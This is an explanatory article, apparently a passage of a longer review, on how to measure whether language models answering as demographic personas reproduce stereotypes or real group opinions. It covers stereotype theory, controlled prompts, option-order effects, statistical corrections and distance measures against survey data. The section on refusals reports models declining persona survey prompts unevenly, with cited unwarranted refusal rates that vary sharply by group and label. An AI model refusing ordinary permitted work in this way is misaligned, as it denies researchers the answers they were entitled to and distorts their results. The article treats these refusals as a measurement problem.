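# Measuring how language models' answers change with demographic personas, and whether they reproduce stereotypes or real group views

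## What persona conditioning is, and what would count as a stereotype

Persona conditioning means giving a language model a description of a person, usually a demographic one, and having the model answer as that person. The description can be one word for a gender or a paragraph covering age, home state, religion and party. Researchers and companies treat the answers as a guide to what women, rural voters or blind people would say, but the answers may be caricatures. Checking this is hard, partly because it takes good data on the real group and because social scientists and philosophers don't agree on what a stereotype is.

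A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the text already there. For example, "orange" is more likely than "door" after "she peeled the", but less likely after "she unlocked the".

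A persona prompt puts an identity before the question, so every token of the answer depends on it. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) uses a very short one, "You are a [identity]", with groups such as Republicans and Democrats. The model continues the text in whatever way its training makes likely, rather than drawing on a survey of Republicans. Its training text about Republicans was written by Republicans, Democrats, journalists and novelists, mostly without labels showing which of them wrote it.

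### What people use it for

The most ambitious use is the synthetic respondent, a persona-conditioned model whose answers stand in for a survey participant's. Verasight (2025), a survey firm whose business competes with this method, described the popular version in mid-2025 as giving a model a real person's demographic and political traits and asking how that person would answer a set of questions. By then, some start-ups selling AI replacements for respondents had reached high valuations.

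*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) draws on 15 papers to identify four reasons for putting an identity in a prompt. First, some questions only make sense for a member of the group, such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" Second, anyone can answer questions on topics such as immigration, but identity plausibly matters to the answer. Third, annotation work, such as labeling posts as toxic or harmless, is partly subjective, and a developer may want the labels that different groups would give. Fourth, a company testing a product may want a wider range of reactions. Wang and colleagues point out that this last reason depends on the others, since personas can only widen the range if identity makes a difference in one of those ways.

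Personalised assistants are a less closely related case, in which the description is of the user and the model should suit its answer to that person instead of speaking for them. The model still relies on the same associations, so if it is wrong about what older people want, it will give older users answers that don't suit them.

### Where the method came from

Persona conditioning entered political science with *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, which *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and newer models have long since replaced. Language models were already criticized as biased, but they proposed that GPT-3 might contain many biases, each typical of a different sort of person. Describing a person to the model could then bring out the matching bias.

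"Out of One, Many" wrote a first-person backstory for each of thousands of real survey participants and gave GPT-3 the task that the participant had faced. The paper was looking for algorithmic fidelity, which it defined as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in particular human groups. It called for four kinds of evidence: readers should be unable to tell the output from human text, they should be able to infer the persona from the output, the output should follow naturally from the backstory, and the links between demographics, attitudes and behaviour should match those in human data. It set no numerical threshold for any of these.

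They also dealt with an awkward fact about training data, which is that the people who write on the internet are a skewed sample of any electorate. Their fix was to draw the backstories from a representative survey. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories

The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people, and the model supplies P(V | B), what each kind of person does. Using the survey's P(B) corrects the mix of people but not the model's errors about what those people would say.

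For voting, the researchers used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a standard academic source on US public opinion. The backstories gave race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether the person discussed politics with family and friends. The 2012 and 2016 backstories also included home state and feelings about the flag. The researchers then measured the probability the model gave to each candidate's name after "In [year], I voted for".

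| Election and candidate | GPT-3 | ANES participants | Correlation, persona with participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Romney | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016, Trump | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020, Trump | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

The correlation is tetrachoric, a measure of how closely two yes/no variables go together, with 1 as a perfect match. The 2020 figure is the most interesting because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The match was poor for pure independents, and worst in 2020.

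Still, US vote choice is about the easiest test one could pick, because the backstory includes party identification, which strongly predicts the vote. In a harder test using the 2016 data, the researchers gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human data and in the model's data. The average difference between the two was 0.026.

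Their remaining experiment bears most directly on stereotypes. Survey participants had each listed four words for Republicans and four for Democrats, and GPT-3 did the same when given their backstories. The researchers hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance. The participants' lists were largely their stereotypes of the two parties, so a model that matches them is faithfully reproducing stereotypes that real people hold. Here, representing a group's views faithfully conflicts with avoiding stereotypes.

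Argyle and colleagues limited their claim of a match between model and human answers to groups, rather than individuals, and to US politics. They wanted researchers to establish fidelity again for each new topic.

### A changed answer and a matching answer

Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B answer yes to a yes/no question. The group perspective of A is the full spread of answers its members give when asked, which is 55% yes and 45% no. "Yes" alone is not A's perspective, because 45% of its members answer no.

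The persona effect is the change in a model's answer when one attribute of the persona changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Researchers can measure it without human participants, but they need survey data to check whether it matches the real difference between the two groups the personas describe. A large effect can be far from that difference, and if the groups agree on the question, the model should show no effect. Showing that personas change a model's answers therefore doesn't establish that the answers move towards the groups' real views.

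### What a stereotype is

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport defined a stereotype as an "exaggerated belief" tied to a social category. Zhao and colleagues treat this as the standard view in social science. The definition fits someone who thinks nearly everyone in group A would answer yes and nearly everyone in group B would answer no.

Defining a stereotype as an exaggerated real difference works less well where the groups don't differ. Zhao and colleagues tested such a case by showing people abstract art and inkblots and asking what they saw. A model then guessed from the words alone whether a Republican or a Democrat had written each answer. When people answered for themselves, 49.3% of the guesses were correct, which is about chance. When people predicted what Republicans or Democrats would see, the figure rose to 65.0%. The researchers gave the same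 task to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its answers under a persona prompt were just as hard to sort by party (50.5%), but its predictions of each group's answers were sorted correctly 90.4% of the time. The differences in those predictions did not build on any that existed among people. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination, as opposed to exaggeration. GPT-4o mini was already an old model when the paper appeared in July 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the distinction still holds.

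The most precise account of exaggeration comes from economists. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from a "kernel of truth": people pick up on real differences between groups and then give them too much weight. What comes to mind first about a group is whatever is most distinctive of it, which they measure with a representativeness ratio:

R = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

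Bordalo and colleagues use the belief that Floridians are old as their worked example. They give the age shares from the 2010 census, and dividing those shares gives the ratios.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 |

The over-65s have the highest ratio but the smallest share. Picturing a Floridian as a pensioner therefore reflects something true about Florida, but it is wrong for five in six Floridians.

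In the model, a person multiplies each trait's true share by a weight that grows with its ratio, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For group A, the ratio is 55/45, or 1.22, for "yes" and 45/55, or 0.82, for "no". If the weight equals the ratio, the believed share of "yes" rises from 55% to about 65% in A and falls from 45% to about 35% in B. If the weight is the ratio raised to the fifth power, the believed shares of "yes" are about 90% in A and 10% in B. Bordalo and colleagues also allow for a case where only the most distinctive answer comes to mind, so the person believes that everyone in A says "yes" and everyone in B says "no".

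Which answer is distinctive of a group depends on the group it is compared with. If A is compared with a group C in which 70% say yes, A's distinctive answer becomes "no", because 45% of A say no against 30% of C (a ratio of 1.5). A's own answers have not changed. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with sets of mundane objects. They kept the target set fixed and changed the comparison set, and participants' estimates for the target shifted as predicted. In survey data on Democrats and Republicans, they found that people overstate the average differences between the parties, and overstate them more where the ratios are more extreme.

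On a question with two answers, the kernel-of-truth mechanism can only exaggerate a real gap between groups. If a model shrinks or reverses the gap, some other mechanism is involved.

### The dispute over accuracy

Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, thinks his field is wrong to treat stereotypes as generally inaccurate. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he counts more than 50 studies that compare people's beliefs about groups with data on those groups. Nearly all the correlations between a sample's average beliefs and the data exceed 0.50, as do about half of those for single individuals. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large. A 2015 journal review by Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*,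 makes the same case. Jussim also objects to defining stereotypes as false beliefs, because researchers would then have to show that a belief is false before calling it a stereotype, and they seldom do.

Bian and Cimpian reply that Jussim measured the wrong kind of belief. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which data can confirm, from generic beliefs, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept that generic claim even though few mosquitoes carry the virus, but reject "books are paperbacks" even though most books are. People who hear an unfamiliar generic claim also tend to assume it holds for more than 90% of the category. Bian and Cimpian think most stereotypes are generic, and that people rely on these more than on their own statistical estimates when they judge a stranger. Jussim answers that they offer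 no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that someone can agree that Alaska is cold without thinking every day there is freezing.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. A correlation shows whether beliefs rise and fall with the facts, but not whether people get the size of the differences right. Someone who doubles every true difference between two groups still gets a perfect correlation of 1. Jussim's numbers are therefore compatible with considerable exaggeration, and he concedes that political stereotypes generally do exaggerate. A later review by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall assessed direction and size separately, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reported for the news site PsyPost in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*. Across 57 studies of beliefs about men and women, people got the direction of the difference right about 85% of the time. They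 overestimated the size of differences in personality and social attitudes, and underestimated it in cognitive abilities and occupations. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider, who concluded from the older literature that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

A strong correlation with survey data therefore doesn't rule out stereotyping by a language model. Differences between personas' answers don't prove stereotyping either, because the groups may really differ.

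### Accurate and still objectionable

Some philosophers would say that a stereotype can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter, Spencer, who believes that a Black diner will tip badly and can cite studies of average tips in support. Basu grants that Spencer reads the evidence correctly and bears no ill will, but holds that he still wrongs the diner. The standard reply is that any wrong lies in what Spencer does, such as giving worse service, since people can't choose their beliefs at will. Basu thinks we also owe each other something in what we believe. But Basu takes it as given that Spencer seems to commit a wrong and tries to explain why, so the paper may not persuade readers who don't share that intuition.

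Munton's *Beyond accuracy* argues that a statistic holds under certain conditions, and that people who know it make tacit, often mistaken assumptions about where it applies. This flaw is not specific to race. The 55% for group A may be correct for one country in one year but useless as a prediction about the next member of A someone meets.

*What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (Beeghly, 2021) rejects the idea that stereotypes are false by definition. According to *Book Review* (Puddifoot, 2026), Beeghly's later book goes further and counts any judgement of a person by group membership as stereotyping. It holds that stereotyping, when wrong, is wrong for many different reasons. Puddifoot objects that this leaves people who disagree about a case with no way to settle it. So broad a definition also can't be used to measure whether a model stereotypes when it answers from a demographic persona, because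 every such answer would count as stereotyping.

To measure stereotypes, we need to define them as beliefs that data can contradict. Here, a stereotype is a belief about a group that exaggerates or invents a trait or opinion, or attributes it to every member. By this definition, a model that gives 55% and 45% isn't stereotyping if surveys find the same figures. Basu could still object to how someone uses the 55% figure, which survey data can't settle.

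Percentages can miss what a model invents about a group. In the summer of 2023, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the views on immigration of a person with impaired vision. The answer dwelt on "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Its position on immigration might be typical of blind people, but the focus on eyesight shows the invention. Detecting this requires comparing the answer with what members of the group, and outsiders imitating them, actually write.

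### Three models and one question

Here is the 55/45 question again, with three models that get it wrong.

| | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% | +10 points |
| Model that exaggerates | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Model that compresses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Model that reverses | 45% | 55% | −10 points |

Exaggeration means that differences between groups are larger in the model's answers than among people, and compression means that they are smaller. Reversal means that the difference is the right size but the groups are swapped. Only exaggeration fits the popular idea of a stereotype, but a company that relied on a model with any of these errors would draw false conclusions about A and B.

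A single yes from a model answering as a member of A is very weak evidence of which kind of model gave it. The exaggerating model says yes 90% of the time, the faithful one 55%, the compressing one 50%, and the reversing one 45%. Asking once as A and once as B helps only somewhat. A yes from A and a no from B looks like the stereotype, and the exaggerating model gives that pair 81% of the time, but the faithful model also gives it 30% of the time and the reversing model 20%.

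Pooling the groups makes the errors even harder to detect. If A and B are the same size, 50% of people answer yes overall, and all three models also produce 50% yes answers. A pollster would naturally check this overall total first, and it would match despite every error in the table.

How a researcher records the answers can also create an error. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every member of A and 0.45 for every member of B, and both figures are exactly right. A researcher who always takes the likelier answer will record "yes" for 100% of A and 0% of B. Argyle and colleagues rounded at 0.50 in this way when they compared votes, but this caused less distortion because their backstories differed from person to person.

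Researchers then collect many answers from the model, or read its answer probabilities directly, and compare the gap between personas with the gap between the same groups of people. A couple of dozen answers are enough to reveal an 80-point gap, but a 10-point gap takes many more. With 100 independent answers for each persona, the margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 14 points, too wide to tell the faithful model from the one that compresses the gap. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 760 answers per persona for a single wording of a single question. Over a whole questionnaire, researchers can summarise the comparison with a stereotyping index. This is the share of variation in the model's answers that group membership explains, minus the same share among people.

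## Isolating how much the persona changes the answer

Almost any edit to a prompt changes a model's output a little, so a difference between two personas' answers is easy to find. It is harder to rule out other causes, such as the wording, the order of the answer options or chance.

### The controlled comparison

To isolate a persona's effect, a study can keep the question fixed and change one attribute of the persona. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) gave four models a prompt that began "Pretend you are", followed by an age, a race, a gender and a news headline. The models rated the persona's reaction on six scales, such as calm to angry. The 12 personas combined two ages, three races and two genders, and the researchers paired each one with the same 600 headlines. For any given headline, the prompts for a 25-year-old Black man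 and a 25-year-old white man therefore differ by one word. The models (GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5) are small, but newer than those in most studies of this kind.

The next step is to add a condition with no persona. If a model answers yes 70% of the time as a woman and 50% as a man, its answer without a persona shows which label moved it. This only works if the prompts otherwise match. AlDahoul's team opened the no-persona prompt with "Imagine you are capable of emotions", which the persona prompts lacked, so they use that condition only to describe the models' default. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses better-matched prompts in its survey tests. Both prompts describe an adult living in the United States, and only one adds the person's age or sex.

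The matching matters because adding personal details of any kind can change an answer. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave models Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. Adding any persona lowered the models' agreement with the Reddit users' verdicts by up to seven percentage points. Someone who compared only a female persona with no persona could have mistaken this drop for an effect of gender.

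Researchers can read answer probabilities directly from open models, but many hosted models return only text, so researchers have to ask each question repeatedly and count the answers. To check the direct method, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, each of their survey questions 100 times. They compared the counts with the probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.034, compared with 0.25 between random answers and real people's answers. This suggests that the two methods give similar results, though they tested only one model.

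Repeating an identical prompt is useful only if the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, is above zero. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. AlDahoul's team set the temperature to zero and ran each prompt six times, but changed the order of the options between runs.

### Log odds and percentage points

Zhou's team define the persona effect as a difference in log odds. If p is the probability of "yes", the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. With p₁ for one value of the attribute and p₂ for the other, the persona effect is

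d = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

The scale makes a large difference to which effects look big.

| Change in "yes" | Percentage points | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 0.85 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 0.70 |

On the log-odds scale, a move from 90% to 95% is nearly as large as a move from 50% to 70%, and a one-point move close to certainty is larger than a ten-point move around 50%.

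Log odds match how a model chooses between two tokens. It computes a score for each, and the log odds are the difference between the scores. A persona that always adds the same amount to the score for "yes" therefore has the same effect in log odds wherever the model starts. Percentage points are more useful to a pollster, who wants to know how many answers change. Log odds alone can make a model look very sensitive to personas when hardly any of its answers differ, while percentages can hide an effect near 0% or 100%. AlDahoul's team had this second problem when they told the models that a false headline was false. Claude's and Llama's ratings were then so close to the positive end that personas had little room to differ. Reporting both scales along with the starting percentage is safest.

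### What training does to persona effects

Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes, ranging from age and gender to using a wheelchair and enjoying pottery. Each prompt had one statement about the person, a situation and two options. The situations called for an opinion, a decision or a judgement of someone else's behaviour. The researchers tested seven pairs of open checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a model trained further to follow instructions.

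This training changed the average size of the persona effects by a factor of between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair. Within a single model, the direction of the change can depend on the attribute. In OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fine-tuning on example answers amplified the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of 57 attributes and three kinds of question, but the gender effects shrank in all three kinds. Someone who tested OLMo 3 only on gender would have concluded that fine-tuning made it less sensitive to personas. Zhou's team did not establish why the gender effects shrank.

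They also tested whether a researcher can measure these changes once and reuse the result. They fitted a multiplier to each combination on 181 questions and used it to predict the effects on 45 new ones. In OLMo 3, this cut the typical error by only about 4% compared with using a single multiplier for everything. Multipliers taken from another model did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, even after rescaling. When they reworded the prompt but kept the same model, new measurements predicted the effects better than the old ones did in all six models tested. A persona effect measured on a different model or with a different prompt wording is therefore a poor substitute for a new measurement.

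Effects also shrink when the prompt includes more detail about the person. In the base models, a trait placed inside a full personal profile had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. At that rate, a trait that alone moved an answer from 50% to 70% would move it to about 52% at most. One-line personas make it easy to isolate an attribute, but they probably exaggerate its effect in the long profiles that companies write for synthetic respondents.

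### More responsive, less like people

A model that reacts more strongly to personas can represent groups less accurately. Zhou's team tested this with US survey data, using questions that have two possible answers. For each of eight model families, they compared the checkpoint that was more sensitive to personas with the one that had best fitted human answers on a separate set of questions. In six of the eight families, the more sensitive checkpoint predicted people's answers less accurately.

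A model that always predicts 50/50 on a two-answer question has a prediction error of 0.69 nats. For Qwen2.5, choosing the more sensitive checkpoint added as much as 1.41 nats. Errors this large come from overconfidence. If 60% of a group say yes and the model puts yes at 99.9%, it has the majority right, but its error is about 2.8 nats, four times that of the 50/50 guess.

Temperature calibration, which divides all of a checkpoint's log odds by one number chosen to fit human answers, largely removes this disadvantage. Dividing by 10, for example, turns 99% into 61% and 90% into 55%. After calibration, the more sensitive checkpoint was worse by at most 0.005 nats in all eight families, so the problem lay mostly in the scale of the probabilities. Human data on 32 questions were enough to set the number. Because the more sensitive checkpoint was also always the trained one, the study can't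 show that sensitivity itself does harm.

Calibration cannot fix a model that puts the groups in the wrong order. If the calibrated model gives 61% for older people and 55% for younger people, and surveys find the opposite, dividing both log odds by a different positive number will not reverse the order. To see how common this is, Zhou's team split the human respondents into two halves and picked 141 group differences that were clear in the first half. In the second half, 95% of them had the same direction. The trained models got the direction right for 57 to 70% of them, where guessing would get 50%, and for three of the seven models the researchers could not rule out chance. The base models scored about the same, at 54 to 70%, so training did not create the problem.

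I find this the most worrying result in the paper for anyone who wants to use synthetic respondents.

A pollster can correct a model's overconfidence with a little survey data, but can't correct the direction of a difference without already knowing the answer. After calibration, adding the group to the prompt reduced the error by only 0.006 to 0.015 nats in the four models with published figures, while a 50/50 guess was 0.11 nats from a perfect match. These are all small models, and larger ones may do better.

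### The same person, introduced differently

Most persona studies introduce the persona in only one way. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and found that 30 addressed the model directly ("You are a..."), 14 described someone in the third person, and 4 used a mock interview in which the persona has already stated their race and gender. They combined each format with three kinds of label: a plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), a form-like one ("a person of gender 'female'") and a title with a surname ("Ms. Garcia"). They tested all nine combinations on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, all of which now have successors. The personas covered 15 groups, made by pairing five racial or ethnic categories with three genders.

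The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, 100 for each prompt. In one case, the prompt format affected even the language of the answers. All the prompts were in English, but Gemma 3 27B wrote 69.5% of its self-descriptions in another language when asked to "think of" a Hispanic person, and none when the same label appeared in an interview.

Names and interviews also reduced the number of marked words, which are words unusually common in text about one group compared with a reference group. In Llama 3.3 70B, names produced about 14 fewer marked words per group than plain descriptions, and interviews produced about 12 fewer than direct instructions. In OLMo 2 7B, each reduction was about 4 words.

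On 100 survey questions, the format mattered less. OLMo 2 7B came closest to real people, with an average distance of 0.14 for direct instructions with a plain label and 0.12 for interviews. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse on average than random answers. Lutz's team concluded that larger models can represent groups less well, but overconfidence is a likely cause of the larger models' poor survey results. Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying the majority opinion, but it assigned more than 99.9% of the probability to a single option in 88% of cases, so calibration might have changed the ranking.

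Names have also been proposed as a way to make answers sound less like an outsider's. But if a persona changes the answers less when a name signals the group, the model may be stereotyping less, or it may not have recognised the group. For example, the surname in "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" was meant to suggest a Black American, but some of the models took him for a man from Paris.

Weeber and colleagues found that results also depend on the cue in personalised assistants, where the persona describes the user. They compared six cues, made up of two versions each of a name, an explicit statement and an earlier conversation. Seven models answered 1,666 questions on topics such as health, salaries and politics, giving about 10.5 million responses. For each cue, the researchers ran 24 tests, looking for differences by age, gender and race on each of eight tasks.

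| Cue | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 of 24 |
| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

A researcher who used only names would report almost no bias, while one who used explicit statements would report it nearly everywhere. On the Reddit posts and political writing, explicit statements even reversed the pattern between Black and white users that earlier conversations had produced.

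Yet the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Some questions get a yes whoever is asking, which is enough to produce a high correlation even when personas change the answers. The gaps between personas are small compared with the gaps between questions. Real conversations are the most natural of these cues, but they also differ in topic, which Weeber's team did not control, so some of the nine differences may come from what people had talked about.

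### Answer order

Models often favour an option because of its letter or position. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A when A was heat, and still answered A when they moved electrical, solar or light energy into that position. But heat kept 32 to 44% of the probability in those three orders, so averaging the probabilities over all four orders puts heat clearly first.

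Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner raised the problem for survey answers in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), and later studies still find it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that several models still changed their answers when two options swapped places. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found order effects in every model it tested on four-option questions.

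If a model's preference for the first option shifts the log odds by the same amount for every persona, it cancels out when the persona effect is measured in log odds, but not in percentage points. For example, a model might answer "yes" 50% of the time with a male persona and 70% with a female one, a gap of 20 points or 0.85 in log odds. If "yes" is listed first and this adds 2.2 to its log odds, the figures become 90% and 95.5%. The gap is still 0.85 in log odds but falls to 5.5 points.

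The order preference doesn't cancel out if it differs between personas. When Zhou's team reversed the options, the persona effects correlated with the originals at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the checkpoint, so option order could explain some of the apparent persona effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a larger distortion, but one with no systematic link to the persona prompt. Reversing the response scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

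The usual remedy for order bias is to present the options in every order, or in both directions, and average the answers. *GYROval* (2026) considers this the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text, because telling the model that the order is random does not remove the bias. Lutz's team kept a fixed order to save computing time, which weakens their survey results. AlDahoul's team used all six orders of their three options and kept a rating only if at least four agreed. This removes answers that depend on order, but also close cases in which a persona might have changed the answer.

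### Refusals

Refusals can make a model's answers appear to differ between personas when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a model would answer yes and no equally often for two groups, but for one of them it refuses half the times it would have said no. Out of 100 attempts, that group has 50 yes answers, 25 no answers and 25 refusals. A researcher who drops the refusals will record 67% yes for that group and 50% for the other.

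Refusal rates differ enough between personas for this to matter. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a stigma questionnaire as 627 personas. It refused at least once for 61.2% of the personas who had not finished high school, but for only 4.2% of those with some college education. It also refused for 42.6% of very religious personas and 7.8% of somewhat religious ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports an average unwarranted refusal rate of 14.68% with personas, much higher than without them. For the persona "black", some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

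The wording of a persona label can affect the answer as much as the group it names. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) found that Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of prompts when assigned the persona "black person" and 3.00% when assigned "african-american person". The model is old, but a gap that large between near-synonyms is a good reason to try more than one label.

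Refusals also complicate the case for interviews. Lutz's team removed texts in which the model refused or spoke as an AI, and interviews generally produced more of these. With Gemma 3 27B, such texts made up as much as 100% of the output for some combinations of prompt and group, so its low count of marked words in interviews is based only on the texts that were left. It is better to report refusals for each persona and treat them as a result, as *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* does in its open-ended test, where refusals made up 1.6 to 6.1% of answers.

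### Ruling out chance

Testing many personas is likely to produce some false alarms. AlDahoul's team had 368 usable estimates of the effects of race, gender and age. If personas made no difference, about 18 would still count as significant at the usual 5% threshold. The team used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/368, the second with 0.05 × 2/368 and so on. It counts as significant the last p-value that falls below its threshold and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%. Zhou's team mostly used the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

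Weeber's team corrected for comparing several personas within a test, but not for running many tests. At their 1% threshold, 24 independent tests have a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The single significant result for names in the system prompt could easily be a false alarm, but false alarms can't explain 20 significant results out of 24 for explicit statements.

The number of questions also matters, because asking one question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for that question but little information about others. AlDahoul's and Zhou's teams therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole headlines or questions, instead of treating every response as independent.

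Even a properly corrected significance test can mislead, because it only shows that two prompts produce different answers. Alongside 162 personas, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested a control set of 30 versions of "helpful assistant", such as "fruitful facilitator", which should all produce the same behaviour. On questionnaires about seven attitudes, given to seven models, answers differed significantly among the 30 versions in 35 of 49 cases, and among the real personas in 44. Significance alone therefore barely separates a change of identity from a change of wording. The size of the variation separates them better, since answers varied more across the real personas than across the versions of "helpful assistant" for every attitude and model.

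AlDahoul and colleagues report one of the stronger results by these standards. The models gave Black personas more negative reactions than white ones in 82 of the 84 significant comparisons. The gap remained for headlines unrelated to race, when the option order changed, and after correction for multiple tests. But the persona prompts all used "Pretend you are" with an explicit racial label, so the evidence ties the gap to that label in that prompt. Before attributing the gap to the persona more generally, researchers would need to show that it is larger than the variation among paraphrased prompts, has the same direction when a name or an interview conveys the person's race, and remains when they count the excluded answers.

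## Comparing persona answers with survey answers from real group members

Researchers give a model the persona of a demographic group member, ask it a survey question that real members of that group have answered, and measure how far apart the two sets of answers are. Calculating the difference is simple, but deciding what counts as close is harder. Surveys are also imperfect records of what people think.

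### Getting two distributions to compare

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out much of the standard procedure in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built a test set, OpinionQA, from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with separate results for 60 demographic groups.

The human distribution is the share of the group choosing each option. Pollsters usually weight these shares so that someone of a type the poll under-sampled counts as more than one person. To get the model's distribution, the researchers put the persona before the question, label the options with letters and read the probability of each letter as the next token.

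In one of their examples, the persona was a Democrat and the question was how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model's log probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Raising e to those powers gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers near zero. Dividing each by the total and rounding gives 55%, 45%, and 0% for the other two. Santurkar's team compared refusals separately, because "refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

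Researchers can estimate a group's answers by reading the model's token probabilities, counting its repeated answers, or asking it to state the group's percentages outright. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how these methods can give different results even for a group's most likely answer. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model seemed to compress or exaggerate group differences depended partly on whether they read token probabilities or sampled full answers.

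### Three distances

Suppose 50% of a group agree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 20% disagree, while the model's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%. We call the people's shares p and the model's q.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q| = ½ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20

This is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, here 20 in every 100.

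Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, m, which is 60/25/15 here:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) = ½ (0.0304) + ½ (0.0328) ≈ 0.032 bits

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answers. If someone draws one answer from either the people or the model, with equal probability, the divergence is the average amount of information the answer gives about its source. Some papers instead report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which would be 0.18 here, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

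Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes the order of the options into account. It adds up the differences between the running totals. After the first option these are 50% and 70%, and after the second they are 80% and 90%:

W = |0.50 − 0.70| + |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.30 steps

So the average answer has to move 0.3 of a step along the scale. Dividing by the scale's two steps gives 0.15 on a range from 0 to 1.

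Other models can have the same total variation from these people and be wrong in quite different ways.

| Model (agree / neutral / disagree) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.20 | 0.032 bits | 0.30 steps |
| 30 / 40 / 30 | 0.20 | 0.031 bits | 0.30 steps |
| 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.112 bits | 0.40 steps |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.118 bits | 0.20 steps |

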